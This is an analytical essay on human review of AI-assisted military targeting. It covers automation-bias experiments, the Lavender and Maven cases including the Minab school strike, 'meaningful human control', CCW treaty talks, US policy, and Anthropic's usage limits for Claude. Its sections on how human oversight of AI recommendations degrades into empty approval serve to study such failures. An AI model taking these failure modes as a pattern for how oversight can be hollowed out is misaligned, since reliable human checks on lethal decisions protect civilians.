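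### What the reviewer needs

To catch such a mistake, the officer needs information that does not come from the machine. A confidence score of 91 per cent does not help, because software that has misclassified a clinic as a command post calculates the score from the same error. A new image from another drone, a call to an observer nearby, or an independently maintained list of medical sites might help.

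A reviewer also needs time to use the information he has. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot who supervises an armed drone and picks targets from a list that its software supplies. Under time pressure, the pilot might not notice that one of the listed targets is a civilian aircraft. The time available depends partly on how many targets each reviewer handles. In a ten-hour shift, an officer with 40 recommendations can spend 15 minutes on each, but with 400 he has only 90 seconds.

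Competence matters too, both in reading the evidence and in knowing the software's typical mistakes. But expertise gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists examined 50 mammograms and rated each one with the help of a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

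The officer must also be free to refuse. He will probably approve the doubtful cases if his superior wants a written explanation for every refusal and none for an approval, if his superior expects fifty targets by evening, or if he expects blame for every enemy he lets go. Jungherr and colleagues similarly write that a person formally in the loop must be able to understand the system, monitor it, step in, and answer for the outcome.

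These conditions can hold for one part of a decision and fail for another. An officer who cannot check whether a house is a command post may still see that it stands beside a crowded market, and refuse the strike because too many civilians would die. He has accepted the machine's factual classification of the house but made the value judgement about the strike himself.

### One hundred recommendations

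Suppose a system recommends 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and a human reviewer rejects 2 of the wrong ones and approves the rest. The army then carries out 98 strikes, all approved by a human, and 8 of them hit the wrong target. The error rate is about 8 per cent, instead of 10 per cent without review. The review does some good, but much less than people might expect when told that "a human approves every strike".

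The number of refusals does not show how well a reviewer is checking. If 10 of 100 recommended strikes are wrong, a reviewer who rejects every fifth recommendation without looking will stop, on average, 2 wrong strikes and 18 correct ones. The remaining strikes are as likely to be wrong as before.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected (of 10) | Correct targets rejected (of 90) | Strikes carried out | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
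|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Glances at each | 2 | 0 | 98 | 8 | 8.2% |
| Rejects every fifth without looking | 2 | 18 | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Checks each against another source | 8 | 9 | 83 | 2 | 2.4% |

An army could measure this in exercises by labelling a known clinic as a command post and seeing whether its reviewers notice, just as airport security services test their staff by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Without a test like this, the army does not know which row of the table describes its reviewers.

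Better software may make the reviewer less attentive. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people accept more wrong advice from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The army may still make fewer mistakes. If only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and the reviewer never catches it, the result is far better than 8 wrong strikes in 98, but the reviewer contributes nothing to the improvement.

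### Experiments on following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when good evidence shows that it is reliable. Either can lead to deaths, so the aim is to trust a system about as much as its reliability warrants.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser then gave its answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing, and whether its answer was right.

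Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The chance of changing after AI advice was about 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew a little more and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be so, but changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had no sound judgement of their own to give up.

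Participants deferred much more in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as showing enemies or civilians. A robot gave its view, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

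When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and in 67.3 per cent in the second, which had 423. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 and 66.7 per cent, respectively. In the first experiment, their initial answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but when the robot had disagreed, only 53.8 per cent of their final answers were right. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the instructions had reminded them that errors could kill children.

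Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. The experiments therefore show what people do when they have a machine's opinion and hardly any other information.

Later experiments give a more mixed picture. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had been to university. In the easier rounds, anyone could check the answer by looking carefully at the aircraft. When the AI's advice in those rounds was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the young civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and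 practice scores. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians largely ignored how well tested the adviser was.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain this, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians and were much better from the start, getting 77 per cent correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. They were also not experienced officers fighting a real war.

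Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice, so it seems to include many people whose first answer was right and who had no reason to change it.

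Advisers can also influence value judgements. For *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose how to divide millions of deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended sparing civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway, but there is no sign that the robot had more influence than the human.

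People do not always rely too much on a machine. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), people looking for undersea threats relied on an automatic aid to a reasonable degree. But the aid did not improve their detection when they were alert, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

These results suggest that people resist wrong advice much better when they can check it, as the cadets could and Holbrook's participants could not. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and the radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though they could see the evidence. Holbrook and colleagues propose that reviewers should have to think before they see the machine's recommendation. That seems sensible but insufficient, because their own participants had already committed to an answer before they heard the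 robot's.

### Two mistakes by air defence crews

In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output.

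The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it from a smaller screen during a battle. Some of the crew may have misread the correct data, or never seen it, rather than distrusted Aegis.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents to a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation that favoured automatic settings by default. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide,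 and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have corrected itself as the Tornado changed course.

Neither "trust the machine more" nor "trust it less" would work as a general rule, since the first might have saved the airliner and the second might have saved the Tornado. Both crews needed a quick way to check what they believed against a second source, such as another radar or a controller who knew which aircraft were due.

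### Lavender

The best-known accusation of empty approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. It reported that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It also reported that the army had checked a sample by hand and found about 10 per cent of the names to be wrong, then allowed officers to treat the list almost as an order. One officer recalled that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and added nothing but a stamp of approval.

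If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that the target is a man would find few of them. It would catch the mistake if a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, who cite a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the claim about approval in seconds was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

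Outsiders cannot settle how long officers spent on each name. But the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer moves the problem from the officers to their commanders. If commanders knowingly accepted a level of confidence at which many names would be wrong, the most important decision was theirs, and an officer who applied their standard conscientiously would still have approved many of the mistakes. That would be a failure of human judgement about how much risk to impose on civilians, and would have little to do with automation bias.

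### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that 123 children were killed, and a UN fact-finding mission counted more than 150 deaths in all. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Most public information about the cause comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg.

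The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, satellite pictures had for years shown a wall between the two, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst reportedly noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard base.

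The US military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence to help staff find and prioritise targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Maven recommended the school site. But as The New Indian Express points out, the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Under US policy, the label "semi-autonomous" does not fit Maven because it is not a weapon, and people chose where to send the Tomahawks.

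David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but that does not show that anyone could have discovered the mistake. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, the staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir had never promised. Palantir built tools to perform this check after the strike.

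The reviewers may also have had too little time. The officials said that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the military had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people worked in parallel and planners can prepare targets long beforehand, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

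None of these failures required AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had relied on outdated maps and databases, and none of the many human reviewers caught the error. AI may have made reviewers more likely to miss such an error by letting fewer people handle more targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven before the war matched the performance of a targeting cell in Iraq with only twenty people instead of more than two thousand. A smaller staff has fewer people who might know that a building is now a school.

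### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often call the control that empty approval lacks "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review new weapons, introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013. The group started from two judgements that it expected most people to share: that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding the situation, is not exercising control either. The group chose the word "meaningful" to exclude the second case.

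The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and likely effects, and who recognises that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

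Suppose a commander sends a Harpy, the loitering munition that homes in on radars, to destroy a radar that is guiding missiles towards his aircraft. He wants to end the threat without killing civilians. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack, which roughly fits his aim of ending the threat. If a school bus stops beside the radar, the Harpy still dives, because it detects only radio signals. It therefore fails to track the commander's reasons along a busy road. It probably does track them during a ten-minute search over a fenced hilltop that scouts have just checked, because a bus is very unlikely to appear there.

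The tracing condition is easier to meet with a Harpy than with some newer munitions. An officer who has trained with the Harpy can know which signals attract it and what its warhead does. The munition that mistook a farmer's load of pipes for a rocket launcher failed this condition, because the operator who approved the strike did not know the software's weakness and nobody else had all the relevant information. Human approval of an attack is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to pass the test, since a Harpy over an empty hilltop can pass without it.

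Some critics of autonomous weapons will find that second result unacceptable because they want a person to judge every target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account instead requires that human reasons govern what the weapon does, and people can sometimes secure that in advance by choosing the right place and time to use it.

### Two objections, and command as an alternative

A common objection is that nobody knows what "meaningful" means. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) observes that there is still no consensus and that the government experts at the UN now speak of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Neither that phrase nor the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" is much more precise. A general standard can be somewhat vague, provided that people can say what would count as failing it. A reviewer who misses eight out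 of ten known mistakes in an exercise has clearly failed, though people are more likely to disagree about one who misses three.

The other objection is that control defeats the purpose of autonomy. A Phalanx crew cannot call an observer about a missile that will arrive in seven seconds, and an operator cannot supervise a drone when jamming has cut the link. Hepworth and colleagues argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. This is a fair criticism of any version that requires approval for each attack, but not of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, under which a Phalanx on the open sea could be under control without anyone approving each burst. Where the objection does apply, requiring approval may still be justified. If a strike on a suspected command post can wait ten minutes, speed is a weak reason not to check whether the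 building is a clinic.

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control with "meaningful human command". They draw on mission command, a Prussian approach that many Western armies profess to follow. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risk she will accept, and lets her subordinates work out how to achieve that result. In Australian military doctrine, command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control covers only having subordinates carry out orders. Hepworth and colleagues expect the human role to move from control towards command as machines become more capable.

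Mission command works because subordinates understand the purpose behind an order, so they notice when following it would be pointless or wrong. A munition that searches for tanks has no such understanding. Hepworth and colleagues partly acknowledge this by answering "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. Future systems may follow a commander's intent much better, but an army would have to demonstrate that in tests before relying on them. Until then, calling the relationship between commander and weapon "command" risks crediting the weapon with understanding it lacks.

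The proposal does direct attention to the people who decide how reviewers work. A junior officer cannot give himself more time, connect two databases or lower the number of targets due by evening, but his superiors can. If they don't, adding another person to approve each strike may do little except give investigators one more person to blame.

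## Where rules draw the line

Delegation comes in degrees, but a legal limit on it need not be arbitrary. A town can sensibly fine people for driving at 51 kilometres per hour, even though no driver becomes dangerous by going from 50 to 51. The danger to pedestrians rises steeply with speed, so the town has to set a limit somewhere, and drivers can remember a round number. Choosing 50 over 48 is arbitrary, but the danger to pedestrians is a good reason to choose 50 over 150.

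The CCW already contains a limit of this kind. Under its 1996 rules on mines, at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or by artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. The exact cutoff of 120 days is somewhat arbitrary, but it makes sense to set the limit in months rather than decades, because an army rarely needs a hastily scattered minefield for more than a few months and farmers need the land permanently.

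Lawmakers could also set no speed limit and tell people to drive carefully. Montana did this for daytime driving in the 1990s, until its supreme court held that "reasonable and prudent" was too vague to convict a man who had driven at 85 miles per hour. The law of war mostly resembles a duty to drive carefully, because it requires each attack to be discriminate and proportionate. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether to add something like a speed limit. A fixed limit is easier to apply, but it also catches careful drivers on empty roads. Its supporters therefore have to show that leaving the judgement to each driver, or to each army, would do more harm.

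### Limiting what a weapon may attack

The Red Cross would distinguish between autonomous weapons that target objects and those that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ban would cover a sentry gun that fires without an operator's approval, and a munition that searches a district for men who match a description.

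The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which a weapon that fires at whoever matches a profile could be used without a significant risk of breaking the law. It might attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also warns that police forces may start to use these weapons. Human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort, and such a weapon is poorly suited to judging when that applies. Criminals and armed groups might also acquire the weapons or modify them.

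These last two reasons matter because a ban would cover even the harmless cases that defenders of autonomous weapons can always describe, such as a gun on a sealed border strip where only enemy soldiers ever walk. Factories that make guns for the strip can also sell them to a government that wants to clear a square of protesters, and no rule about careful use in war would prevent that. People who think killing by machine violates human dignity can support the same ban without relying on any prediction about police or criminals.

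The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change. An army may borrow a civilian bus to move troops in the morning and return it by noon. A munition launched while the army has the bus could attack it after its return, when it is full of ordinary passengers. Earlier drafts by the chair of the expert group included this restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

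Without this restriction, an army could get around the ban on targeting people by setting its munitions to target pick-ups instead of their drivers. The restriction would put armies at a disadvantage, though. Ukrainian drones reportedly search supply roads for lorries, and many wartime lorries are civilian vehicles pressed into military service. Under the ICRC's rule, an operator would have to choose each of those lorries as a target.

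Even together, the two rules would still permit some attacks that kill people. A Harpy could dive at a radar and kill the crew beside it, and a munition could destroy a tank whose crew were about to surrender. Neither rule would cover software that lists people for officers to approve, because the software is not a weapon.

### Requiring predictable effects

The Red Cross also wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrict the development and use of all others, Anews reports. How predictable a weapon is depends as much on its surroundings and how long it searches as on its software.

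Suppose a munition's software mistakes one farm vehicle in a thousand for a rocket launcher. A commander sends it to search 20 square kilometres for an hour, during which it will encounter about five farm vehicles. If there are no launchers in the area, the chance that it attacks a farm vehicle is about 0.5 per cent. Another commander sends an identical munition to search 500 square kilometres of similar country for six hours. It will encounter about 750 farm vehicles, and if its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that it attacks one is about 53 per cent. Testing the software alone would not reveal this difference in risk, which comes from the size and length of the search.

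A workable rule therefore has to limit area and time as well as error rates. It also has to address a weapon's effects, because a landmine's victims are unpredictable even though its mechanism is perfectly predictable. The July draft, for example, prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires, according to the ICRC.

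A predictability rule can prohibit some weapons that a ban on targeting people would allow, such as a munition that searches a whole province for tanks using software that nobody has tested in snow. But it would allow a weapon that reliably recognised men with rifles and killed them. Its main weakness is that nobody has agreed how predictable a weapon must be, and without a number the rule only requires commanders to be careful. A 0.5 per cent chance of killing a farmer may be acceptable when the alternative is shelling the whole area, and unacceptable when a drone with an operator is available.

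### Requiring human control

A rule about control could require a person to approve each target, or require only that human reasons govern what the weapon does. The first, stricter rule would forbid any weapon that selects its own targets. It would permit target lock, because the operator has marked a particular lorry before the link fails. It would also forbid the Phalanx in automatic mode. That ban is hard to defend, because no crew could approve a shot at a missile seven seconds away, and hardly anyone objects to shooting down missiles. The strict rule would therefore need an exception for defence against incoming weapons, which would give armies a reason to describe other weapons as defensive.

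The looser version, which resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, would allow the Phalanx on the open sea and a Harpy over a hilltop that scouts have just checked. It would allow much the same uses as a predictability rule, since a commander can only control a weapon in advance if she can foresee what it will do. The main difference is that it also requires someone who understands the weapon and can be held responsible for it.

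The strict rule is clearer, but an army can obey it without letting anyone make a real decision. To prevent approval from becoming a formality, the rule would also have to require enough time, information and freedom to refuse, and those are again matters of degree.

### Whether anyone could check

An inspector examining a parked Altius drone could not tell whether its next operator would have to approve each strike, because that may depend on a setting. Software can move a weapon across all three lines. An engineer can remove the approval step, enlarge the search area or add "person" to the list of target types without changing the outside of the drone. Arms control has worked best with things inspectors can count, such as missiles and stocks of mines.

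A rule about targets is easier to check when it depends on hardware. If a munition's only sensor is a receiver for radar signals, it cannot recognise a person, and an inspector could confirm this by opening it. If the sensor is a camera, the software determines whether the weapon detects tanks or people. Investigators may sometimes recover that software from wreckage, as Ukrainian investigators reportedly did with a Russian drone. But finding code that can recognise people would not prove that the drone attacked them, because a weapon also has to recognise people to spare them. The investigators would have to find out what the software did after recognising a person.

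Judging whether a weapon is predictable requires test results, which armies keep secret because the results would show an enemy how to fool the weapon. The results also go out of date with every software update. A rule requiring human approval is easier to check because approvals can leave records. A weapon could store who approved each target, when, and based on which image. An investigator could check these records later if the army under suspicion handed them over unaltered.

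Networked weapons are even harder to check. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari describes networks in which one sensor spots a possible target, another component confirms it and a third attacks it. These roles may change with the circumstances, and he concludes that people cannot always determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. An inspector might find nothing objectionable in a surveillance drone, a computer or a missile launcher on its own, even though together they can attack without anyone's approval.

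A rule may be worth having even if nobody can verify compliance. The CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers provides for no inspections, yet such lasers have not become ordinary weapons. Soldiers, lawyers and engineers often obey a rule because it is the law, and some of them may report colleagues who break it. But armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers. An army whose drones keep losing contact with their operators because of jamming has much more to gain from letting the drones choose their own targets, and it would suspect its enemy of doing so.

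### What the government experts adopted

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised them for a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements characterise lethal autonomous weapons, confirm that the law of war applies to them, and require human judgement and control to ensure that their use is lawful. They also include measures on responsibility and on reducing risk at each stage of a weapon's life.

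The experts describe the weapon by what it can do, so an army cannot take a weapon out of the category just by switching on an approval step. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari argues that the description may cover too much. It refers to weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. The earlier wording left out things like a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without the station. The chair said the new words meant the same, but Sari doubts it. On a literal reading, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed information to one, and states might then have to give it the legal review that the law of war requires for new weapons.

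The prohibitions in the drafts mostly repeat existing law. A December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) prohibited using these weapons to attack civilians, which the law already forbids with any weapon. The draft also added some practical duties. States were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that they could not use lawfully, except in the smallest number needed for training and developing countermeasures. They were to destroy even those once they no longer needed them.

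The final negotiations removed all mention of design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the adopted version. Weeks earlier, the ICRC had told the experts that testing and predictability were essential to making human control meaningful. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

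In den Bosch's summary suggests that predictability partly survived, because the measures to reduce risk require that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This is a weaker safeguard, since an army can claim to understand a weapon more easily than it can claim that the weapon recognises tanks reliably, which engineers can measure. The experts also adopted neither of the ICRC's additions, a ban on targeting people and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, which were the two proposals most like a fixed rule such as a speed limit.

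Human Rights Watch still considers the elements a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and the ICRC had said the same of the fuller July draft. That is a reasonable tactical judgement, since adding to a shared text is easier than starting again. Austria was more openly disappointed. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but called the remaining agreement no minor feat.

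### Two more years of talks

In November 2026, the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to Anews, they are to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. It could be a binding protocol, but nobody has promised one.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Their proposal failed because the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains.

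Counts of the treaty's supporters vary with the forum and the question. In September, 76 states backed moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, about 55 per cent of its members. By the end of the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty. In the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states voted in October for a resolution calling for negotiations, and five voted against. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the result in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. All UN members sit on this committee, and the full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December. Such a resolution does not oblige any state to negotiate, so a government risks little by supporting it.

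Russia's delegate told the September meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for additional preventive bans. He added that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. He accepted the need for human control, but said each state should decide what form it takes. This condition greatly weakens the requirement, because a state that defines control for itself can call almost any arrangement control.

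The United States has also opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its delegates have long argued at the talks that the law of war already covers these weapons and that automation can help soldiers obey it, for example through munitions that disarm themselves if they find no target. CNA suggests a simpler motive, which is that the countries developing the most advanced AI weapons want fewer restrictions. That is probably true, but it doesn't make their argument wrong. Existing law does forbid the worst uses, but a general duty of care may not be enough when two armies are racing to automate and each judges its own conduct.

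Austria wants a treaty to provide legal clarity, because otherwise each country will interpret the law differently. Its delegate warned that further discussion without a clear aim would not settle the remaining disagreements. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch told reporters in March that other supporters see a gap in accountability, since the law of war places duties on states and individuals but not on machines. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the law places no duties on howitzers either, and the people who fire them are still bound by it. A treaty could still help by specifying what people must do before they launch an autonomous weapon.

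The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" since 2018. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, he asked states to agree by 2026 to ban those that no human controls or oversees "and which cannot be used in compliance" with the law of war. The "and" can be read two ways. If a weapon has to meet both descriptions, the ban would cover only weapons that are already unlawful to use. If either description is enough, it would also cover a perfectly accurate weapon that no person supervised.

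States that lose patience with the CCW could negotiate elsewhere. They did so for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. Those treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the mine treaty because they fear Russia. Choosing a forum for autonomous weapons is therefore partly a choice between stricter rules and the participation of the main military powers. A strong treaty without them might have similar results, while a weak one that included them might change very little.

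### The American standard

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent.

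The word "appropriate" lets one standard cover both a Phalanx, whose crew can only decide when to switch it on, and a Reaper, whose crew can watch a target for hours. This flexibility is sensible, but the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons, and outsiders cannot easily show that it has decided wrongly.

Parts of the directive are more definite. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) notes that it defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, so an army could not keep that label for a weapon if another program selected its targets. The directive also exempts some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases from needing senior officials' approval, but only if they attack objects rather than people. American policy thus already treats attacks on people as a reason for extra caution, although it does not forbid them.

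This policy may change soon, because a June 2026 memorandum called for an update of the directive within 90 days. The 2023 text applies until a new version replaces it.

In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an order of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start working. The officials in charge planned to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. Such a command needs legislation, but the officials wrote that the secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not act.

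Vincent quotes the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and many unmanned aircraft have pilots on the ground, so the command's name does not mean that its drones will choose their own targets. But buying large numbers of cheap drones creates pressure towards autonomy. If an army has ten drones for every trained operator, it can either fly only one in ten, with a person watching each, or let the software do more.

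### A line drawn by a supplier

Companies can also limit delegation by refusing to supply AI for it. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission to use the Claude AI models, made by the American company Anthropic, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He offered to help the Pentagon make those systems more reliable, and did not claim that killing by machine is wrong in itself. Pentagon officials answered that they had no plans for either of the uses the company objected to, but that a supplier must not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. They then declared Anthropic a risk to the military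 supply chain, and the company sued. The courts gave conflicting rulings in August and September 2026.

The Pentagon's answer has some force, because voters can't remove the head of a company as they can a government, and a country might reasonably worry if its army needed a supplier's consent to use a weapon. But a refusal based on reliability is like a manufacturer's load limit on a crane. The manufacturer knows how the crane behaves under strain, so setting a limit doesn't usurp the builder's authority over the building site. The comparison would fit less well if the company had refused on moral grounds, since its engineers know more than generals about how Claude fails, but not about when killing is justified.

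A supplier's limit also binds only that supplier. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A company may have trouble checking how an army uses its software on classified networks. It can write the limit into a contract or train the model to refuse certain requests, but a request to find lorries in a photograph looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or guides a missile.

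### Lines that better technology would remove

Neither Anthropic's limit nor the Red Cross's ban on unpredictable weapons gives a reason to object to a weapon that works well. Anthropic's limit is meant to be temporary. The company's stated reason for refusing would no longer apply if tests showed that a system was reliable enough for a given weapon. The Red Cross's ban could remain in force forever, but it would cover fewer weapons as engineers improved their software.

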